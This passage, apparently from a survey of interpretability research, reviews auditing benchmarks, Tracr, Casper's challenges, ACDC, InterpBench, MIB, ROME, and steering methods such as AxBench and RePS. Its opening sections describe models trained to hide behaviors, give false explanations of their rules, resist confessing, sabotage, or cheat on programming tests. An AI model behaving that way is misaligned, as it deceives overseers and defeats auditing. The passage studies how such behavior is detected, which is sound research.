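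Interpretability tools helped with some models and hurt with others. The researchers tested sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two forms of steering (changing the model's activations as it runs), and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

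Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models, though they helped in particular cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. But two of the black-box tools led to success in 15 runs.

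In another case, the sparse autoencoder provided good evidence that the agent failed to use. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The tool displayed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures with black-box tools, so a more capable agent, or a person, might make better use of both kinds of tool.

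The comparison also depends on how much help the agent got with each tool. Without the second model to write prompts, the three winning techniques did no better than chat alone. The sparse autoencoder instead ran on 50 generic prompts that might not bring out the hidden behavior. More varied prompts might have improved its results, although the researchers had already refined the tool's output over several rounds.

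Every model in this benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that included two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the three models to conceal their sabotage, so this was an easier test.

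### When asking the model is not enough

A tool may seem to reveal a hidden behavior that the auditor could have discovered just by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. For example, a model might say yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70, and ignore the other seven facts in the prompt. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned no explanation, and others learned to confidently give a false one.

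An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions in new cases. This task is close to the first part of Casper's standard. The table shows the percentage of decisions the agent predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Models with honest explanations | Models with false explanations |
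|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it was honest, but otherwise the agent did best with relevance patching or the plain gradient, which estimate how much each fact in the prompt affected the decision. Casper had expected little from feature attribution methods like these. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

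Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' output to find out why. The gradient methods mostly picked up whether a fact mattered to the decision. The sparse autoencoder's signals distinguished facts in the rule from irrelevant ones no better than chance, and the logit lens mostly reflected which fact it was reading.

Even the gains from attribution were modest. The researchers also tried a program that used only the ten decisions and took a vote among the simple rules that fitted them. It scored 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching, without using anything from inside the model. However, it had an unfair advantage because it was given the form of the rules. Relevance patching was more valuable with three example decisions instead of ten, when it improved predictions by about ten percentage points for models that gave no explanation or a false one.

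Unlike the earlier competitions, this benchmark tested circuit tracing directly, and circuit tracing did not help. But the models were small, their rules were artificial, and the agent could not choose new inputs or run follow-up experiments, as a person studying a circuit would. Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours looking for a better method. After 78 experiments, including some with sparse autoencoders, its best method was only one or two percentage points more accurate at predicting decisions than relevance patching.

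## Networks whose inner program is known

A tester who plants a trojan in a network knows about one flaw but understands the rest of the network no better than before. Mechanistic interpretability aims to recover a whole algorithm, so testing it properly requires a network whose algorithm somebody already knows. Researchers can write the weights directly from a program or train a network on a rule they keep secret. Both approaches date from early 2023, and each turned out to have a drawback.

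### Tracr

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They compared ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens with no familiar object to point it at.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Both read from and write to a list of numbers kept for each position, called the residual stream. Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 with a type of instruction for each kind of layer. Elementwise instructions change the value at each position, as an MLP layer does. Select-aggregate instructions choose a set of positions and average their values,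 roughly as an attention head does.

One of the example programs works out, at each point in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It has three lines:

1. Mark each position 1 if its letter is x, and 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the string x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1. At the third letter the program averages 1, 0 and 0 and gets 1/3. The full output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

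Tracr compiles this in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph that runs from the letters and their positions to the final fraction.
2. It lists every value that each variable could take. The list is finite because the alphabet and the length of the string are limited.
3. It translates each instruction separately into a ready-made component. Marking the x's becomes an MLP block, and the averaging becomes an attention head.
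4. It assigns the components to layers, so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own reserved place in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has four layers. Two do nothing and are included only because a transformer must start with an attention layer and end with an MLP layer, even if the program doesn't need them. The residual stream holds 14 numbers per position: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the running fraction. Because the model is not trained, an interpretability tool is wrong if its description of the model differs from the program.

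However, compiled weights look nothing like trained ones. In a compiled network, each variable has its own place, so a person can often read the algorithm directly from the activations. Trained networks probably rely on superposition, which makes them much harder to read.

Lindner and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by compressing their models. They trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer numbers, kept all other weights fixed, and penalized any difference from the original model in the output or at any layer. The fraction model worked as well with 6 numbers as with 14. The matrix discarded the letters a, b and c, which don't matter for counting x's, and stored some of the other variables in overlapping directions.

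Compression worked less well on a model that sorts numbers. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers and the original ones stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The original recorded each number's destination by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seemed to record it as a single quantity. Compression had made the model more realistic, but the model no longer followed its program exactly, so the researchers had lost their ground truth. They advised treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, since a tool might succeed only because the models are so tidy.

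### Casper's two networks

In February 2023 Casper posted two trained networks and challenged mechanistic interpretability researchers to work out what each one did. He had made up the labelling rules himself, so the solvers could not pick convenient ones.

The first network sorts pictures of handwritten digits into two groups by a secret rule and gets 95.58% of test pictures right. The second is a one-layer transformer that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of all possible pairs, and it scored 97.27% on the other half. To win, an entrant had to find the rule and justify an explanation of the mechanism. Neel Nanda helped fund the prize.

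Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge within a few months and described their method in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023). They began with the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. They plotted its activations along the two directions in which they varied most, and the pictures formed a V, with one group at the corner and the other along the arms. They then ran feature visualization on all 200 neurons. Some of the images looked like a handwritten "1" and others like a photographic negative of one.

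Casper had supplied a picture of a particular "1" as a hint. On the plot, it lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay along the other. So the rule put a picture in one group if it was very similar or very dissimilar to that "1", and in the other group otherwise. Casper confirmed this, though his own rule measured similarity slightly differently. The solvers' version matched 96.2% of the network's answers.

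They also tested the mechanism they had identified, in which 48 neurons detect the "1", 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing useful. Their first ablation, setting neurons to zero, failed because the 31 neurons that detect the negative rest below zero, so zeroing them made the network put almost every picture in the same class. When they set each neuron to its own lowest activation instead, disabling the 31 reduced the network to guessing on pictures that resembled the negative and hardly affected the rest. In a causal scrubbing test, 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same under every swap that the explanation allowed.

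In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. It was also a good result for feature visualization, which he had criticized but the solvers ranked among their most useful tools. He regretted giving the hint, because it had let someone else find the rule by playing with the network, without any mechanistic work. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. Still, with the hint, an easier method found the rule equally well, and only explaining the neurons required looking inside the network.

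### A rule that the network never learned

The transformer was harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that its attention layer contributed little, since 92.9% of the answers stayed the same when they froze each head's attention at its average. The rest of the network looks up a score for each of the two numbers, adds the scores, and checks the total against a threshold. It does this twice with different scores, and answers 1 only if both totals pass. Four lists of 114 numbers were enough to reproduce 91.5% of the full network's answers.

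Casper's rule was a short program with several inequalities, square roots and a remainder after division by eight. The solvers did not recover it. They argued that nobody could, because the network had never learned the rule and had instead memorized its training examples in compressed form and interpolated between them.

Casper accepted the challenge as solved "with an asterisk". He could have insisted on the rule, since he had posed the challenge partly to show how hard recovering one is, but he thought the solution was too thorough to refuse. He would have liked an explanation of why the network's mistakes cluster along curved boundaries between the two answers. (Another analysis of the same transformer later arrived at a fairly different picture of how it works.)

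Heimersheim and Hobbhahn disagreed with Casper about what the missing rule meant. They did not see it as a loss, because they wanted to know what the network does, and Casper's program would not have helped them predict its behavior any better. Casper took it as a warning against expecting neat programs inside trained networks. If networks mostly interpolate, he argued, thorough explanations of realistic models will be rare, and even a good explanation may teach people nothing about the subject the model was trained on. One tiny network trained on a deliberately awkward rule is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but it does show that training a network on a known rule does not guarantee a known mechanism.

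The two solutions partly answer the charge of cherry-picking, because they show that mechanistic methods can work on problems chosen by a critic. But several other people tried and got stuck, so two successes by one strong team may overstate how well the methods work for most researchers. Casper called both challenges "completely toy", and later challenges of this kind have mainly stayed at that scale. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, is a monthly series of small networks to reverse-engineer, including one that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

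The solutions do little to answer the criticism about scaling. Two fairly experienced researchers needed about 24 working hours for each network, and Heimersheim spent a couple more days on tests and writing. A commercial language model is many millions of times larger than these networks.

### Automating the search for circuits

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps: choose a behavior and a set of prompts that bring it out, decide which parts of the network to treat as units, and disturb those units one at a time to see which matter. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

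One of ACDC's test cases was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC also needs a second set of prompts without this pattern. It starts at the model's output and works backwards. For each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from the second set and measures how much the model's predictions change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, it permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. In this case ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

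On the indirect-object task, a run took eight minutes on one graphics processor and returned nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the circuit researchers had identified by hand.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods. One learns which parts of the network to keep, and the other chooses them by ranking heads by importance. The table shows how well each method separated connections inside the accepted circuit from those outside it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

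| Circuit | ACDC, signals from other prompts | Better of the two older methods, same setting | ACDC, signals set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (studied by hand) | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.539 |
| Number greater than 17 (studied by hand) | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.701 |
| Completing Python documentation (studied by hand) | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.906 |
| Fraction of x's (compiled by Tracr) | 0.679 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
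| Reversing a list (compiled by Tracr) | 0.200 | 0.577 | 1.000 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly when it set signals to zero, but in the other setting it did worse than guessing on one of them. On the circuits from real language models, the other setting did better. Setting signals to zero may suit compiled models because their unused parts output zero. Someone with a new model would not know which setting to trust, and choosing the one that worked best on compiled models, where the right answer is certain, would have meant using the worse one for GPT-2.

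The scores on real models are also less certain than they look, because the "correct" circuits came from researchers who admitted that their understanding was incomplete. A low score could mean that either the algorithm or the researchers were wrong. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge this, and also report that ACDC tends to miss heads that work against the right answer. When the threshold was low enough to find these heads in the indirect-object circuit, ACDC also returned many heads that the original study had not mentioned.

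ACDC's eight-minute run found nine of the 26 heads, and people had chosen the task, the prompts and the threshold. Later summaries can make the method sound more finished than it is. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), for example, credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks without human help.

ACDC also doesn't automate forming a hypothesis, the step Casper considered hardest. It shows which parts are connected, but a person still has to work out what each part is for. It makes circuit research much faster, but Conmy and colleagues considered it a research tool, too immature for uses where society depends on knowing exactly how a model behaves.

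### InterpBench

The mechanism of a compiled network is known with certainty, but its weights are unlike those of naturally trained networks, whose mechanisms are uncertain. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to follow a given program internally, aiming for both a known mechanism and realistic weights. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

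They begin by assigning each part of the program to a part of a new network that has more attention heads than the program needs. Training then rewards the network for three things:

- It gives the right answer.
- When the researchers swap in an activation from another input at an assigned part, the output changes just as the program's output would under the same swap.
- When they do this at a part with no assigned role, the output doesn't change.

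The last requirement was new. Without it, parts of the network with no assigned role tended to do some of the computation, which made the supposed ground truth false. The researchers trained their main networks with this requirement until they passed both kinds of swap every time on held-out inputs. The weights were distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network, whereas most of a compiled network's weights are zero.

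Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods of finding circuits. ACDC clearly beat the method that learns what to keep. Conmy's smaller set of tasks had left that difference in doubt. But ACDC did not do statistically better than a refined form of edge attribution patching, though the basic form did poorly. Edge attribution patching uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement at once, instead of trying them one by one.

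That ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. The researchers noticed that the gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because training had continued until the networks were perfect. This would put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. The ground truth is also imperfect, because some parts outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them. And each network does only one task, while a language model uses the same parts for many. Gupta and colleagues therefore left out sparse autoencoders, since their networks have too few features for a fair test. They argue that a method that fails on networks this easy can't be trusted on large ones. That makes the test useful for eliminating bad methods, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is good.

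### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In 2025 Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, which uses real language models: GPT-2 small, two models of modest size, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Researchers had already studied two of its four main tasks, indirect objects and two-digit arithmetic, at length. Mueller's group chose the other two, simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects and school science questions, because hardly anyone had looked for circuits in them. The less-studied tasks and a hidden set of test questions give some protection against a benchmark that suits the methods it tests.

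Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so MIB measures whether a proposed circuit behaves like the whole model. Let m be the strength of a model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit is then

(m of the circuit − m with everything removed) ÷ (m of the full model − m with everything removed).

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the full model. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and MIB combines the results into two scores. One measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across all sizes, so 0 is best. The other adds up faithfulness across sizes, so higher is better, with no upper limit. A score above 1 on this second measure means that some of the circuits preferred the right answer more strongly than the full model did. Such a circuit might help someone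 improve a model, but as an explanation it has the same fault as the indirect-object circuit that outperformed GPT-2.

The table gives the first score for Llama 3.1, the largest model. The figures come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition based on MIB.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
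|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Basic attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Refined version, varying inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Refined version, varying activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

All three methods do far better than chance, so researchers can now automatically find small, faithful circuits in a model with billions of parameters. This is real progress on the scaling problem since Casper wrote. The basic method needs the least compute, yet it performs about as well as the others on every task and does best on the hard science questions. On smaller models, the refined versions are sometimes clearly better. With Qwen 2.5 on indirect objects, for example, they scored 0.01 and 0.02, against 0.15 for the basic method. Every method scores worse as the questions get harder,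 and the almost perfect results are on the two tasks that circuit researchers had already studied extensively.

Three teams entered the competition's circuit track. One averaged the scores of several existing methods, which scored 2.43 on the second measure for GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for the better of the refined versions. Another discarded connections whose effect switched between helpful and harmful across samples of the data. Its results were excellent in most cases, but it scored only 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama. Arad and colleagues were encouraged by the gains. Three teams is a small turnout for a benchmark meant to unite a field, though the leaderboard remains open.

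MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Suppose a researcher uses a method to isolate the part of a model's activations that represents a city's continent. If the method worked, transplanting that part from Tokyo to Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. Mueller and colleagues found that the best method was one trained to find a specified variable. Sparse autoencoders, which have to discover features without such guidance, did no better than the simple baseline of using individual neurons. This result agrees with their poor performance in blind audits.

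These benchmarks provide the shared tests that critics said the field lacked, at least for methods of locating circuits and variables. However, they measure something narrower than usefulness to engineers. An engineer gains nothing by recovering the program in a compiled network, because the tester already had it. With a real model, MIB awards points for finding the right parts but doesn't require using them to predict or repair a failure. It also excludes any combination of model and task on which the model is less than 75% accurate. This makes sense for a test of circuit-finding, since a model that can't do a task may have no circuit for it, but it removes many of the cases in which an engineer would want help.

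## Experiments in editing and steering models

Many researchers hoped that finding the right parts of a model would also let engineers know where to change it, for example to correct a wrong fact without retraining the whole model. This kind of control by guided edits is the second part of Casper's standard. Researchers have tested it by permanently changing a few of a model's weights and by steering, which leaves the weights unchanged.

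### Causal tracing

The best-known attempt at guided editing began with a search for the place where a language model stores a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record its activations.
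2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of what the sentence is about.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one position in the text and one layer (or a few neighboring layers), then let the model finish.

In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. The restoration run shows how much of that loss each place can recover:

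tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and restored activations) − p(Seattle, with noise)

For instance, if restoring the activations at one position and layer raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect there would be 0.499. Repeating this for every position and layer shows which ones carry information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model in the Mary and John experiments. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring activations just before the answer also helped, as expected, but the effect in the middle of the network was new and came mainly from the MLP layers. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored facts about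 a subject, and that attention layers later carry this information to the end of the sentence.

### ROME

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats one weight matrix in an MLP layer as a memory that takes in a key, representing the subject, and returns a value, representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME has to make the Space Needle's key return a new value:

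1. It finds the key, k, by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle" and averaging the activations that enter the matrix.
2. It finds the new value, v, by searching for an output of the layer that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to the model's general idea of what the Space Needle is.
3. It replaces the old matrix W with

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

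Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimizes the disturbance to other memories. The edit is "rank-one" because the change to W is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning, here meaning further training on the new statement alone. They used false statements to which the model initially assigned a low probability. They checked whether the model now gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one, whether it still did when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the right answers for similar subjects. The table shows the percentage of successes on each check for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and a combined score that is low if any of the three percentages is low.

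| Method | New answer | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects unchanged | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND, a network trained to produce edits | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but corrupted related ones. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes protected the related facts, but the model often failed to produce the new fact when the prompt was reworded. ROME avoided both problems. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

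This result clearly beats the baselines in the study, but they were fairly weak. An engineer who fine-tunes a model could also train it on reworded versions of the new fact and on related facts that should stay the same. The comparison also left out the simplest alternative, writing the new fact in the prompt.

Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and models edited with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic measures had missed. The edits also work in only one direction, so a model that has learned a new answer about the Space Needle may still give the old one when asked about Seattle's landmarks. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and did not intend it for large-scale use because it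 edits one fact at a time. Their next method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

ROME seemed to be a good example of understanding that leads to control. Causal tracing had pointed to the middle MLP layers, and edits in those layers worked. Meng and colleagues had also edited different layers and found that, averaged over many facts, the edits generalized best in roughly the layers where tracing effects were strongest.

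In January 2023, Hase and colleagues checked whether this also held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one. Many seemed to be outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should have more trouble changing these facts at layer 6, where it usually edits.

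It worked no worse on them than on the others. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

When Hase and colleagues pooled the results from all the layers they had edited, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. An engineer would therefore do better to edit the same early or middle layer for every fact than to trace each fact and edit the layer where it seems to be stored.

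ROME succeeded at almost every layer, which makes these percentages harder to interpret. Its average score for producing the new answer was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. There was therefore little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest.

But the result also held where edits succeeded less uniformly. Hase and colleagues tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they varied the goal of the edit. With a model that correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain, they tried to make it output "Sweden", to erase the answer "Spain", and to strengthen that answer. They also tried to make the model output "Spain" after adding noise to the university's name, a setup almost identical to causal tracing. Across all these methods and goals, the choice of layer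 explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The finding also held for a different model, a second set of facts, and another way of locating them.

The editing tool worked, but the localization that was supposed to justify it did not predict where it would work. Ideas about the inside of a model, such as treating an MLP layer as a memory, did help produce ROME, which is a good editor. The results contradict a more specific claim, that finding where a model keeps a fact shows where to change it.

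Hase and colleagues suggested that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to store it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. They admitted it would be surprising if many layers could store the same fact, since reordering a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

A defender of the original work can reply that Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, which fits with ROME's success at so many layers. This is a fair reply, but if one middle layer is as good as another, an engineer still doesn't need to trace the fact before editing it.

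Hase and colleagues still defended causal tracing. They argued that it can correctly show where a model carries information about a fact, even if the result is no guide to editing. Tracing had also drawn attention to the last piece of the subject's name, where ROME does work better than at other positions. They thought interpretability would probably improve editing eventually, and cautioned that they had studied only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights.

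Researchers continued to use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes experiments with ROME, MEMIT and two newer editors on a two-layer toy model. Causal tracing gave the first MLP layer higher scores, so the researchers edited that layer.

### Edits at random places

In many interpretability studies, researchers edit the part of a model that seems responsible for a behavior and treat the expected change as evidence that they have found the right part. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strong this evidence is in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

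Wang and Veitch repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot with 1,024 attention heads. Li's group had trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Pushing these heads' activations in the "true" direction made the chatbot more truthful. As a control, Wang and Veitch did the same to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Changing the selected heads worked much better, and changing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most readers would have accepted this as good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

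Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location, instead of using a direction calculated from the activations. They trained a small change, acting only through the chosen heads, to make true answers more likely than false ones. Applied to the 16 selected heads, this stronger edit made the chatbot about as truthful as unrestricted training did, but it often worked just as well on 16 random heads.

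Wang and Veitch tried editing single heads because 16 might give an editor too much freedom. They tested 24 heads chosen at random and found five that each worked about as well as unrestricted training. None of the five had an accurate probe. If several unrelated heads can each control a behavior, controlling it through one of them doesn't show that the behavior is located there.

The study covers a single behavior in one small model, and the selected heads did retain a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But it identifies a control missing from much of the earlier work, which is to make an equally good edit somewhere else and see whether it fails. The criticism is weaker against ablation, as in the dog-neuron example, because removing a neuron doesn't involve training a replacement behavior.

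### AxBench

Steering is another way to use an interpretation to control a model. If a researcher knows which direction in a model's activations represents a concept, adding that direction while the model runs should bring the concept into its answers. Prompting is an obvious baseline, since one can also ask the model to mention the concept.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these options on Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They used versions with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights, tested two layers in each, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer. The methods included:

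- Prompting, in which another language model wrote an instruction for each concept.
- Fine-tuning, including LoRA, a cheap version that trains a small addition to the weights, and LoReFT, which trains a change to the activations.
- A difference-of-means vector. The researchers averaged the model's activations on 72 texts that contained the concept and on 72 that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other.
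- Sparse autoencoders, using the feature whose published label named the concept.
- ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. A fluent answer that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept gets 3 ÷ (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. An answer with a zero on any grade gets 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

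| Method | Average of all four settings | 9-billion model, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.191 |
| Direction from a probe | 0.098 | 0.108 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, and the margin was larger on the larger model. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than even the difference of means, which takes one subtraction to compute. This happened even though every concept came from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features and so had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

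A language model had written the labels on that list, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly responsible for the low scores. They also tried choosing features by how well each one detected the concept in the training texts. This greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

### Choosing better features

A plausible explanation for that last result is that a label based on the texts that activate a feature can be accurate and still be a poor guide to steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguished features that respond to something in the input from features that affect the output, and found that few did both well. One feature in Gemma 2 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no visible effect at first and, at higher strength, made the model write "school" over and over. Another feature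 pushed the model towards the word "hair". At the right strength, it turned a sentence about a woman in the distance into one about a girl with messy hair.

Arad's group therefore kept only features that clearly raised the probability of their associated words. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, up from the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu's group had reported. But much of this gain appeared even without selection. Arad's group got 0.293 and 0.387 when they repeated the original test using all the features, perhaps because they had drawn different instructions or because the grading was unstable. The selected features also cover fewer concepts, so they don't help an engineer whose concept was dropped. Prompting had scored about 1.07 at both layers.

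Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They then steered with the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. However, the concepts differed from those in AxBench, and the simpler labels also raised the score for prompting, which remained higher.

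Jørgensen and Hansen thought prompting was a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. An engineer has no reason to care whether the comparison is fair, and they agreed that it doesn't matter for most practical purposes. They described steering with features as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

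### Training better vectors

Steering improved more when researchers trained the vectors directly. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped create AxBench, introduced a training method called RePS in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. It uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the target concept and one without. The researchers train the vector so that adding it makes the first answer more likely, and removing its direction from the activations makes the second more likely.

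Prompting scored higher than a single RePS vector on the 9-billion-parameter model (1.075 to 0.892 at layer 20) and on a newer 27-billion-parameter model (1.547 to 1.269). On the 2-billion-parameter model, the vector scored higher than prompting at one layer (0.756 to 0.698) but lower at the other.

In the same study, steering clearly outperformed prompting on one task. Models had to obey 20 rules about what to leave out of their answers, while users wrote prompts designed to make them ignore the rules. On the 27-billion-parameter model, an instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.275 out of 2, one placed after it scored 0.135, and a RePS vector scored 0.734. Users could more easily persuade larger models to ignore their instructions, apparently because those models were better at following the user's. Against another kind of attack, which fills the prompt with examples of rule-breaking,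 steering did about as well as an instruction placed after the user's message.

Engineers could use RePS because users have a harder time overriding a change to a model's activations than overriding a prompt. It is less clear that interpretability deserves the credit. Researchers in that field did much to develop the idea RePS builds on, that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. But RePS finds its vector by training on example answers, so nobody has to know beforehand how the model represents the concept.

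### The side effects of steering

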